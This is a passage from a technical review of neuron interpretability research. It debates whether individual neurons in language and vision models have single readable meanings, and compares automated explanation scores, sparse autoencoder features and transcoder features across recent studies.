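Here x is the vector that enters the MLP, and g and u are the neuron's two learned vectors. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero, so the first factor works as a gate. When the gate is open, the activation has the same sign as the second factor. GPT-2 XL's neurons have no gate and their activations go only slightly below zero, so each neuron effectively has one pole.

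Each pole of a neuron can have a single job while the neuron as a whole has two, so the 90 percent for Qwen3-32B is not the share of neurons with one meaning. The 70 percent for GPT-2 XL is the better figure to compare with 1.7 percent.

### From cats and cars to V shapes

Cammarata's best-known example of a misread neuron comes from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google introduced in 2014. The neuron, called 4e:55, responds to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. In 2020, Cammarata, Chris Olah and their co-authors presented it as a clear example of a neuron that mixes unrelated concepts. Cammarata now thinks it detects a pointed V shape that cats' faces and the fronts of cars share.

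The neuron's other responses fit this description. DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026) reports that it also responds to foxes' faces, rising flames and jets of water, while soft, round shapes suppress it. A pool table activates it, but a dobermann's face and a snail's shell don't. "Cats and cars" predicts none of this, so "V shapes" is the better description. Cammarata had seen the same images hundreds of times without noticing the pattern.

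However, he has since qualified the claim. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a 30 October revision explains that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is the feature they share. "V shapes" is too broad a description for predicting the neuron's activations if a cat's face activates it much more than an equally sharp V with no animal or car in it.

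IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. An abstract enough phrase can cover almost any two things, so a shared property is good evidence of a single role only if it predicts how the neuron will respond to new inputs, including inputs that should not activate it.

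### Five causes of apparent polysemanticity

Cammarata regards polysemanticity as often a fact about the observer, who has not yet found a good explanation. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes his list of possible causes:

- bad tools for observing the neuron
- bad explanations based on those tools
- bad learning, because of the network's architecture, its training data or something else
- recursive generalization, in which a neuron branches out in a few related directions
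- superposition.

If low scores reflect weak explainer models, poor tools should produce poor explanations. One neuron in a frontier language model fired mostly on "pr", but also on some Bengali text and on web addresses in Base64. Cammarata expected this neuron to finally be an arbitrary mixture. But the decoded addresses contained "pr" words, and translating the Bengali also led back to "pr".

In another case, a neuron for the Titanic that seemed to have several unrelated functions was often detecting that the word "boat" was about to come next. The tool had missed this because it used only the preceding words as context. In 2023, GPT-4 worked from short excerpts and made only one attempt, which could easily have led to both kinds of mistake.

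Low scores caused by bad learning or superposition would instead reflect problems with the units themselves. Recursive generalization is harder to classify, because it makes a neuron respond to several things, but those things are connected in a way an explainer could find.

### Recursive generalization as a rival to superposition

In recursive generalization, a neuron starts with one trigger, and new triggers branch off from earlier ones as training continues. Cammarata's example is a neuron that detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and finally "do it yourself", a phrase that doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would find no connection. Cammarata first described the idea in a 2021 paper on neurons that respond to both images and text, but he hadn't yet watched neurons grow during training.

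If a network packs unrelated things into one neuron, as in superposition, knowing that the neuron responds to musical instruments gives almost no clue to its other triggers. The other triggers are easier to find if they developed from one another, as in recursive generalization, because an explainer can search near those already found.

A single-phrase description that covers only one of three equally strong triggers can score at most about 0.58, whether or not the triggers are related. The "iy" neuron would score higher because a description of the letters "iy" also covers "diy". That description would score about 0.82 if all three of the neuron's triggers were equally common and strong. Recursive generalization therefore predicts high scores only if an explainer follows the branches and is allowed to include them in its description. Omitting weak branches would lower the score less than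 omitting strong ones.

To separate the two hypotheses, Cammarata changed how many neurons a network had. He cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. According to DeepTech, neurons that had each detected curves at a particular angle were replaced by neurons for broader patterns, such as continuous curves and closed loops, rather than by random mixtures. Cammarata also trained an improved version of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes. In small versions, one neuron covered many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for specific cars.

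Recursive generalization predicts this result, but the result is weaker evidence against superposition, which works best for concepts that rarely occur together. Curves at different angles appear together in many images, so packing them into the same neurons would have little benefit. Rare and unrelated concepts would be a harder test.

Cammarata also withdraws a second piece of evidence from the 2020 paper, a circuit in which a car detector seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. He and Olah had thought that the network stored the car in a combination of neurons and that later neurons read it back out. He now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

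One misread circuit doesn't refute the superposition hypothesis. Bricken and colleagues trained large dictionaries that recovered many more features than the layer had neurons, which is consistent with superposition. This evidence isn't conclusive, though, because a sparse autoencoder could also split a neuron that responds to several related things into several features.

### Neurons that became readable because the network changed

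Some of Cammarata's results come from changing the model, not from explaining the same neurons better. When he first studied InceptionV1, he found almost no readable neurons in its last layer. With ordinary improvements to the architecture, but the same model size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of last-layer neurons are easily readable. According to DeepTech, the newer design is ConvNeXt, whose residual connections add a layer's input back to its output. When Cammarata retrains the original design today, its deep layers are still messy.

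That last observation shows that better tools alone did not make the layer easy to read. The rise to 99 percent supports changing the network at least as much as it supports building better explainers.

It also seems to conflict with the vision study by Zimmermann and colleagues. Their participants predicted which images would activate units in GoogLeNet, another name for InceptionV1, slightly more accurately than they did for ConvNeXt. The two results may be compatible, since Zimmermann and colleagues drew units from the whole network and mixed units can pass their test. But the study is a reason not to assume newer architectures are always more readable.

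*Sparse Transformer* (2026) provides similar evidence for language models. It introduces a transformer in which only the most active neurons stay on. GPT-4o-mini described 100 random neurons from their strongest activations, then used each description to sort ten active and ten silent examples. Average accuracy was 0.866, 43 percent higher than for an ordinary network that predicts text equally well. The ordinary network's accuracy was therefore only about 0.61, against 0.5 for guessing. The explainer and the test were the same for both networks, so the gain came from the neurons.

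### Tests of the new descriptions

The best evidence that better explainers help comes from tests on new text. DeepTech describes a test in which an AI agent studied 200 randomly chosen neurons and wrote a description of each. A second agent, which saw the description but not the neuron's activations or weights, wrote texts that should activate the neuron and decoys with a similar meaning that should not. For the descriptions that could be properly evaluated, 76 percent of the intended texts strongly activated the neuron, compared with 11 percent of the decoys.

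The decoys make this a better test than generative accuracy alone, because an overly broad description will produce decoys that activate the neuron. But a description that covers only one of a neuron's triggers could still pass both halves of the test.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is a more technical follow-up to the essay. Cammarata is a co-author, and all the authors work at Goodfire. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them.

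Tigges and colleagues first asked how many distinct roles a neuron plays. They traced which earlier neurons drive it and how later ones use its output, rather than grouping the texts that activate it by topic. They then clustered these small circuits into modes, one for each role. Most neurons had either one mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. For example, one neuron responds to Colorado but has a rare second mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), by Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap, examines neurons' outputs and reports a compatible result, that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of sampled cases.

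Counting a neuron's modes differs from judging whether the texts that activate it share one topic. Two kinds of text that look unrelated can count as one mode if the model processes them in the same way. Counting modes may better describe what the neuron does, but the counts can't be compared directly with earlier judgements of polysemanticity.

Agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions, which Tigges and colleagues tested in three ways. In the first, a detection test, a model given only the description predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was 95 percent accurate when the alternative was random text. Detection tests against random text seldom penalise a description that is too broad. The earlier test, in which 11 percent of decoys activated their neurons, is more informative about such errors.

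The second test was a form of simulation. Tigges and colleagues removed a neuron's activity, measured the damage to the model's predictions, and then replaced the missing activity with values that a model had predicted from the description. The result is

share recovered = damage undone by the simulated activity / most damage that could be undone

On average, the method recovered 73 percent of the most it could restore. For example, if removing a neuron raised the loss by 0.010 and the method could restore at most 0.008 of that, a 73 percent recovery would undo 0.0058, or 58 percent of the total increase. This measure resembles OpenAI's 2023 ablation score. It is more demanding than detection because the simulated values have to work inside the model.

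In the third test, a model wrote new text from each neuron's description. Some of these texts activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a 10-billion-token corpus, so those descriptions had captured at least one trigger precisely.

Tigges and colleagues also apply their analysis of neurons' roles to random directions in activation space, as a baseline. This tests whether a capable agent could find a tidy account of almost anything. The 95 and 73 percent figures cover only neurons, so they show that neurons are describable, but not that they are easier to describe than other directions.

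### The restriction to strong activations

The simulation result applies only where neurons are strongly active. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activation is above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. To justify focusing on strong activity, they removed the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in the selected experts, and loss rose by only 2.9 percent.

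If weak activity hardly affects the model, a description can reasonably ignore it. But considering only strong activations probably makes neurons look more monosemantic than they are. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that neurons are polysemantic over a broad range of activations, while their strongest activations can be as monosemantic as those of transcoder features. A concept may also be missing from a neuron's strong activations, as Hebrew script was in the neurons that Bricken and colleagues studied.

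Cammarata acknowledges that the share of neurons with one job depends on how weak an activation one counts, on depth, and on what counts as one thing. When he examined strong activations more closely in small samples, about 97 percent of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. In his experience, weaker activations mostly add related things. A neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him, and the Titanic neuron responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. He considers the exact percentage unimportant and gave one partly because early readers wanted a rough number.

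Nanda also worries that someone may understand part of what a neuron does without knowing whether they have found everything, and that a neuron that is harmless by itself could contribute to something harmful in combination with others. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that Cammarata agrees the importance of combinations is an open question. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of top models. His estimate is compatible with the 90 percent figure, because most neuron poles could have a clear label even if researchers knew very little about how the neurons work together.

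The choice of text may also matter. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks what documents Goodfire used and suggests testing the descriptions on unusual material, such as nonsense text, system prompts, attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. Van der Ben and colleagues found that descriptions of dictionary features could change completely from one corpus to another, so the concern is reasonable for neurons too.

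### More neurons per token in larger models

The 2.9 percent figure comes from one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) used it as the maximum allowed rise in loss for 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, the group measured the smallest share of neurons the model could keep on each token without exceeding that limit.

In all four families of ordinary (dense) models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons on each token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, from about 37,000 to 1.3 million, so the number needed on each token rose about 20-fold.

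| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Part of the rise may come from the fixed budget. Larger models usually start with a lower loss, so 2.9 percent allows them a smaller absolute increase. That difference is unlikely to account for a 20-fold rise.

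These numbers show that larger models leave more to explain on every token, even if their neurons are narrower and easier to recognise, as Cammarata believes. They don't show whether individual neurons are readable, because a model could use 286,000 neurons on a token and each could still have a clear description.

The study also gives two reasons for caution about Goodfire's choice of model. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the selected experts (7.8 percent), but they also kept all of a shared expert that processes every token. With the shared expert included, they kept about 18 percent of the model's active neurons. When inneratom-ai instead ranked all active neurons together, the model needed 12 percent of them.

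The other reason is that a router can make neurons look more selective than they are. An expert's neurons process only the tokens the router sends to it, so the router has done some of the sorting. In two other mixture-of-experts models, grouping the same tokens with a standard clustering method made neurons look almost as selective as the router's grouping did. This may not apply to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where routing depends much less on the token itself. inneratom-ai have not yet tested that model.

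### How much of the rise comes from the tools

Mowshowitz considers Cammarata's work an important update on how neurons behave, but objects that there was no like-for-like jump from 1.7 to 90 percent. The comparison with 70 percent removes one of the problems, because the subject model is the same. The standard is still different, and the published figures fill only two of the four cells that a proper comparison needs:

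| | Share scoring above about 0.7 | Share judged to have one main meaning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's descriptions from 2023 | 1.7% | Unknown |
| New descriptions from 2026 | Unknown | About 70% |

Older studies suggest that the standard for calling a neuron readable matters a great deal. In Elhage and colleagues' SoLU study, judges working without a language model read only strongly activating text and found 35 percent of neurons in the ordinary models readable. Bricken and colleagues' judge also considered weak activations and gave the median neuron a score of 0. If GPT-2 XL's neurons resemble those in the SoLU study, the looser standard alone could account for about half of the rise from 1.7 to 70 percent. This estimate is rough because the models and judges differed.

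A neuron can have one main meaning and still fail the 2023 test, even with a perfect description of that meaning. Suppose that it fires at full strength on one rare trigger and at half strength on unrelated text that is eight times as common. A judge who looks at strong activations will find a single meaning. On ordinary text, the correlation for a description of the main trigger is

r ≈ 1/√(1 + 8 × 0.5²) ≈ 0.58

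A faulty simulator could also bring the score below 0.7. Conversely, a neuron can score above 0.7 if the ten excerpts happen to leave out its second meaning.

The looser standard explains only part of the rise. The V-shape and "pr" examples show that earlier observers missed real patterns, and the results with decoys show that new descriptions often make correct predictions about new text. There is still no measurement of how much the scores of the neurons that failed in 2023 rise with better descriptions.

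### What a like-for-like rescoring would need

Most of the material for such a rescoring is already public. Bills and colleagues released GPT-4's descriptions of all 307,200 neurons, along with the code for generating and scoring them. The project's documentation, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, lists three kinds of recorded excerpts for each neuron: those with the strongest activations, random samples from several ranges of activation strength, and a completely random sample.

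A sample of 500 neurons would be large enough to detect a substantial change. If 1.7 percent of all neurons score above 0.7, the sampling error would be about 0.6 percentage points, so a rise to even 10 percent with new descriptions would be unmistakable.

Researchers would have to run the old and new descriptions through the same simulator on the same excerpts. Fresh excerpts would be best, since an agent may have studied the published ones before writing its description. Averaging over several sets of excerpts would reduce the noise that van der Ben and colleagues found. The researchers should report one result on top-and-random excerpts, to match 2023, and another on random text, where correlation is better at exposing descriptions that are too broad. The intervention test that Huang and colleagues used could then show whether the neurons that pass affect the model's answers as their descriptions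 imply.

Longer descriptions can also raise the highest achievable score, even if the explainer understands the neuron no better. GPT-4 wrote short phrases in 2023, while an agent may write several sentences that list a neuron's main trigger and related ones. One way to control for length is to test each new description twice, once in full and once in a version no longer than GPT-4's.

Judges would fill the other empty cell by deciding whether the same neurons have one main meaning, using only the excerpts and descriptions available in 2023. They should not know which descriptions are old or new. The sample should also include random directions and artificial units that combine the strongest excerpts of two unrelated neurons. If judges often find one main meaning in the artificial units, the standard is too loose, and part of the 70 percent reflects their skill at finding connections.

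## Do dictionary features keep their lead over neurons in a fair comparison?

Paulo and colleagues found that the median detection score for Llama 3.1 8B's MLP features was 0.26 higher than for its 32 most active neurons. This is some of the best evidence that low scores come from the units rather than the explainer. But features and neurons differ in more than the number of concepts they mix, and the other differences can also change a score.

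### Differences that can move a score

An ordinary neuron has some activation on nearly every token, most of it weak, while a dictionary feature is inactive on almost all text. If a test of whether a passage activates the unit counts any positive activation, many of a neuron's "active" passages will contain only weak activations that no description would predict. Researchers can make neurons as sparse as features by keeping only the k largest activations on each token.

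Rare firing can lower or raise a feature's explanation score. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports that features still beat other units on purely random text, although this test probably underrated them, because a rare feature has little activity to predict in any one excerpt. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) show how a score can instead be too high, using a hypothetical feature that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up 0.01 percent of tokens. A random test set may contain neither, in which case a description that mentions only Socrates gets perfect accuracy, because the scorer correctly predicts that the feature never fires.

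A neuron in a gated MLP can also have one role when its activation is positive and another when it is negative, whereas a feature's activation is never negative. Suppose a neuron's activation is 1 on one rare trigger, −1 on another equally rare trigger, and 0 otherwise. A description of the first trigger then has a correlation of only about 1/√2, or 0.71, with the neuron's activations. If researchers score the positive and negative activations separately, the description of each can reach a correlation of 1.

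The comparison also depends on where researchers read the activations. Templeton and colleagues compared units from different places, and researchers have also used the MLP's output as the neuron baseline. Each number in that output is a weighted sum over all the layer's neurons, so there is little reason to expect it to be interpretable on its own.

Finally, researchers usually leave out features that never fire. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* examined Gemma transcoders in which 19 to 37 percent of features in one layer did not fire on the evaluation text. If a third of a dictionary's features were dead and scored 0.5, the same as guessing, and the rest averaged 0.78, the overall average would be about 0.69. Leaving out dead features is reasonable for judging whether the features that fire are readable, but the average then covers a selected part of the dictionary, while nearly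 every neuron is in use.

### Neurons with a threshold

*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) tests how much of the lead depends on firing frequency. It uses SAEBench, a standard set of tests for dictionary features, which scores descriptions with a form of detection. It scores neurons first with all their activations, then with only the ten largest activations on each token. The table gives the scores for a middle layer in each of two models.

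| Units | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons, all activations | 0.710 | 0.751 |
| Neurons, ten largest per token | 0.772 | 0.807 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.782 | 0.817 |
| Transcoder features | 0.790 | not tested |
| Randomly initialised model | 0.679 | 0.656 |

The threshold changed only which neuron activations counted, but it reduced the lead of sparse autoencoder features from about 0.07 to 0.01 in both models. Ye and colleagues note that differences between methods were typically much smaller than the variation between layers and runs, so a lead of 0.01 means little.

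The threshold also discards most of the layer's output. The ten largest neurons accounted for 16 percent of the variance in the MLP's output in Gemma and 24 percent in Llama, compared with 70 and 59 percent for the sparse autoencoders. The neurons were as readable as the features but accounted for much less of the output.

One of the researchers also judged 50 units of each kind from Gemma 2 2B without knowing which kind each one was. The researcher found a clear pattern in 14 ordinary neurons, 18 thresholded neurons, 15 sparse autoencoder features and 27 transcoder features. Transcoders kept a lead, but 16 of those 27 features responded to surface patterns such as a particular word or punctuation mark.

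The lead on Llama 3.1 8B was 0.01 in this study, while Paulo and colleagues found a lead of 0.26. They also used a threshold, but they kept more neurons per token (32 or 256) and tested units on passages from the whole range of activation strengths.

The range of activations matters because *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* found that neurons look as monosemantic as transcoder features only at their strongest activations. In the paper's sorting test on Gemma 3 4B, Claude Haiku 4.5 saw ten excerpts for each of two units and decided which unit another excerpt belonged to. The test used no written descriptions, so poor wording can't explain why neuron poles did worse than features when the excerpts came from the whole range. Part of the features' lead therefore reflects a real difference between the units, mainly at weaker activations.

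Sparsity has a larger effect when the subject model is trained with it. In *Sparse Transformer*, neurons scored 0.565 in a narrow ordinary network, 0.667 in an ordinary network as wide as the sparse one, and 0.866 in the sparse network. Sparsity raised the score about twice as much as the extra width did.

### Circuits made of neurons

Arora and colleagues instead compared neurons and features by counting how many of each they needed to reproduce a model's behaviour on a task. Such a set of units is called a circuit. If concepts are spread over many neurons, a circuit of neurons should be much larger than a circuit of features.

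Their main task was subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". For each of four sentence patterns, Arora and colleagues used 300 pairs of singular and plural sentences to estimate how much every unit contributed to the preference. They kept the units with the largest contributions, set all the others to their average activations, and tested the result on 40 new pairs:

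faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

Here m is the model's average preference for the correct verb over the wrong one. C is the model with only the circuit intact, M is the full model, and ∅ is the model with every unit set to its average. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit alone reproduces the full preference. Arora and colleagues also removed the circuit and kept everything else. If the circuit is complete, this should make the preference disappear.

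Earlier studies used the MLP's outputs as the neuron baseline. Using the neurons' activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller, though still somewhat larger than circuits of features. The rest of the gap came from the method used to estimate each unit's contribution. The usual method, integrated gradients, averages gradients over several steps between two inputs and can be noisy. Arora and colleagues replaced it with RelP, which treats the model's nonlinear parts as linear around a given input and needs only one backward pass. With RelP, a circuit of about 200 neurons had almost perfect faithfulness and completeness and was as sparse as a circuit of features from the MLP's output.

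This is good evidence that Llama does not spread subject–verb agreement over thousands of neurons, but it shows little about whether those 200 neurons are easy to describe. A neuron with ten unrelated roles could belong to the circuit because of just one of them, and no short description would fit its activity on general text.

In a second experiment, Arora and colleagues asked the chat version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found a circuit of 257 neurons. They picked 23 neurons whose automatic descriptions from Transluce were especially meaningful and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". For five of the six groups, changing the group's strength changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's label. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for instance, made the model name the capitals of other states. On most of 50 such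 questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

At least some neurons therefore have descriptions that fit what they do in the model. But the 23 neurons are only 9 percent of the circuit, and the researchers chose them for their descriptions, so they aren't evidence about the other 234. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

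### Readable features in random networks

Features can also score well because of structure already in the text. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights, which can't predict text. Llama 3.1 70B described and scored 100 features from each sparse autoencoder.

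Features of the random copies often scored about as high on fuzzing as those of the trained models, and for the largest model the results overlapped. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, and scores fell to about chance.

A simplified calculation shows how a random network can have readable features. Suppose that the vector for each token is a sum of a few directions from a long list, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and most entries of z are zero. A random layer that multiplies x by a matrix W produces

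Wx = W(Dz) = (WD)z

The same sparse list z describes the result, with the columns of WD as the new directions. If one entry of z stands for the word "Tuesday", a sparse autoencoder can find a "Tuesday" feature in the random layer's output. The description "the word Tuesday" is accurate and scores well, although the network has learned nothing about the word. Real layers also have nonlinear steps, but small experiments by Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks can preserve or strengthen this sparse structure.

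Even in a trained model, a readable feature may therefore carry information that the model never uses, and its explanation score doesn't reveal this.

Defenders of sparse autoencoders can point to several results in the same paper. Features of random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth, while those of trained models responded to a wider variety of tokens in later layers. Sparse autoencoders therefore found more abstract features in trained models, but the average score didn't reflect this. Scores also differed more between trained and random versions of the smaller Pythia models, and Bricken and colleagues had found a clear difference in one-layer models. Heap and colleagues add that Karvonen and others extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing transformers than from random ones.

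In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the subject model intact and randomised parts of the sparse autoencoder. In one version for Gemma 2 2B, they kept every decoder direction close to its random starting point, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. That version's features averaged an explanation score of 0.88, against 0.90 for a fully trained sparse autoencoder.

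This result is less damaging than it looks, because an explanation score depends on when a feature fires, which the encoder determines, and the encoder was still trained. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the encoder at random values, only about 30 percent of features scored above 0.7, so readable firing patterns mostly had to be learned. The version with the trained encoder does show that a feature can be easy to describe even if its direction in the model's activations is largely arbitrary. The researchers present their results as a criticism of the tests, not as a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

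### Different features from the same data

If dictionary features were the model's own concepts, a second sparse autoencoder trained on the same activations should find mostly the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this by changing only the random starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched those of the same feature in the other run, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

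Two dictionaries trained on the same MLP in Llama 3 8B, each with 131,000 features, shared only 30 percent of them. Two dictionaries for Pythia 160M, with about 33,000 features each, shared 42 percent. When nine were trained on Pythia, about 35 percent of the features in one dictionary appeared in none of the others. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap.

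Shared features had higher explanation scores on average, but some unshared ones also scored well. One unshared feature, with a detection score of 0.87, responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its closest match in the other run had a similarity to it of only 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up the activations, not a complete list of the features a model uses.

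Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the disagreement matters less than these percentages suggest. They trained 96 sparse autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 percent of the other runs, though their criterion was looser because it compared only decoder directions. Features that almost never reappeared fired less often and tended to respond to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. Removing them hardly changed the model's predictions, while removing a quarter as many stable features did far more damage.

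The unstable features also lay in roughly the same region of activation space from run to run, but the runs seem to have divided that region differently. The unstable features are therefore unlikely to be pure noise, but the choice of individual units within the region is partly arbitrary.

Many of the stable features closely match single neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* looked for transcoder features whose encoder and decoder directions both closely match those of one neuron. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, a transcoder with about 32,000 features shared 9,800 of them with a second run, and 7,600 of these matched a neuron. Increasing the dictionary to a million features raised the number of shared features only to 22,000, which is close to the layer's 20,480 neuron poles.

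Across the 13 transcoders in that study, neuron-like features were usually a small part of the dictionary but accounted for about half or more of the activations in late layers. In a published transcoder for Gemma 3 4B, they made up 9 percent of one layer's features and 64 percent of its activations. Comparing neurons with transcoder features therefore partly means comparing neurons with near-copies of themselves.

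### Features that are active most

Averaging scores over randomly chosen features gives a feature that accounts for much of the layer's activity the same weight as one that hardly ever fires. Zhang and Wang object to this, arguing that features should together form a set of atomic interpretable units, which are basic units that an explanation can refer to without breaking them down further. Ideally, features and concepts would correspond one to one, and the set would cover all the concepts, contain no dead features and have only a few features active on any input.

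Zhang and Wang tested whether each feature stands for one concept. They gave a language model a feature's description and three texts, which activated the feature weakly, moderately and strongly. The model had to rank the texts by activation strength, and guessing would succeed one time in six. They sampled more than 28,000 features from over 600 sparse autoencoders and sorted them by dominance, the average share of total activation that a feature contributes.

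The most dominant quarter of features scored 61.8 percent and the rest 64.1 percent. The difference persisted when Zhang and Wang compared features that fired about equally often, but it did not appear in two of the seven architectures. The most active features may therefore be somewhat more polysemantic than the average feature, though a gap of about two points is small. Dominance measures how active a feature is, which may differ from its effect on the model's output.

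Dominant features were also more redundant. Those in the top quarter had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates (features with a similar decoder direction) as the average active feature. In a sparse autoencoder for Pythia 160M, for example, one feature fired on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". They almost never fired together, so an explainer would describe them as two separate features. But when Zhang and Wang added each feature's direction to the model's activations where neither was active, both raised the score of the same next word, "aim", by similar amounts. Each description could perfectly predict when its feature fires without showing that the two features have nearly the same effect.

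### Where features still lead

In yes-or-no tests on strong activations, thresholded neurons score nearly as well as sparse autoencoder features in the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Features lead more clearly when the test includes weaker activations. These results don't directly apply to the low scores of 2023, which came from simulating activations in GPT-2 XL. Those scores are correlations, which already give weak activations little weight unless there are many of them, so a threshold might raise them less. The fourfold lead that Chen and colleagues found for features on simulation could also be more robust than the gaps in yes-or-no tests.

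The lead is largest for rare, specific concepts. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* tested 1,500 two-word phrases, such as "social security", in the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B. For each phrase, the researchers found the unit that best distinguished it from similar text, then checked whether the excerpt that activated that unit most contained the phrase. It did for 76 percent of phrases when the units were transcoder features and for none when they were neurons. The result depends on how the transcoder is trained, since two transcoders for Qwen3 4B reached only 22 and 3 percent. The gap may also be narrower in newer subject models, as neurons in the experts of Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a mixture-of-experts model, reached 20 percent.

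Neurons did better on some tests of how faithfully the units represent the model's computation. Replacing the MLPs with their most active neurons and a trained linear correction changed the model's predictions less than replacing them with transcoders. The researchers had trained the correction partly for this purpose, which may have favoured the neurons. Another test compared how small changes in an MLP's input affect its output with the effects the transcoder predicts. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's similarity to the real MLP was about 0.3. Its neuron-like features alone did equally well, while all its other features together reached only about 0.05.

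Many of those other features may have clear descriptions, but they are a poor guide to how this MLP responds to small changes. The test doesn't cover larger changes, so these features may still matter in other ways. A unit can therefore be easy to describe and still be the wrong one for explaining how the model works.

In other cases, transcoder features are easier to describe than neurons. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", it activates three polysemantic neurons in layer 22, and no single neuron stands for the colour. Transcoder features that combine two to four neurons do respond specifically to red, but the researchers are unsure how far the model itself represents such features.

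## Is a sentence about what makes a unit fire enough?

Nearly all the scores compared so far test a short phrase about what makes a unit fire. Those who blame weak explainers and those who blame the units both tend to take this form of description for granted. If it doesn't suit a unit, even a perfect explainer will score badly on that unit, however orderly the unit is.

A sentence about what makes a unit fire leaves out how its firing affects the rest of the model. It also leaves out any triggers that don't fit in the sentence.

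### What a neuron adds

The last step of an MLP multiplies its neurons' activations by the matrix W₂. Each neuron has its own column w in that matrix, so it adds

contribution = a × w

to the residual stream, where a is the neuron's activation. The activation changes from token to token, but w stays fixed after training. A neuron can therefore only push the residual stream along one line, further when a is larger and backwards when a is negative. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, accordingly treat a neuron as a steering vector (a direction that changes a model's behaviour when added to its activations) that the context switches on and off.

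A neuron's output can be simpler to describe than its input. Predicting the activation a from text means approximating everything the model computes before the neuron, while the output vector w is a single vector that anyone can read from the weights.

Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" both when the model retrieves the name of the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it retrieves the name of the fourth Gospel's author. Transluce's automatic description of when this neuron fires doesn't mention John. Someone sorting its triggers by topic would find computer security and the Bible, and would probably call the neuron polysemantic.

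In this neuron, the gate is open only when the activation is negative, so in practice the neuron adds −w. A reader who looked up the words that w itself promotes would get the neuron's function backwards.

### Reading the vector with the J-lens

Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to find which words a vector promotes. Anthropic's interpretability team introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to read the residual stream. It estimates how a small change at one layer alters what the model is likely to write, at that position or later.

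For a single prompt, calculus gives the answer as a Jacobian, a matrix of the rates at which each number in the final layer's vector changes with each number in the earlier one. The J-lens averages this matrix over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

word scores = softmax(W_U · norm(J · h))

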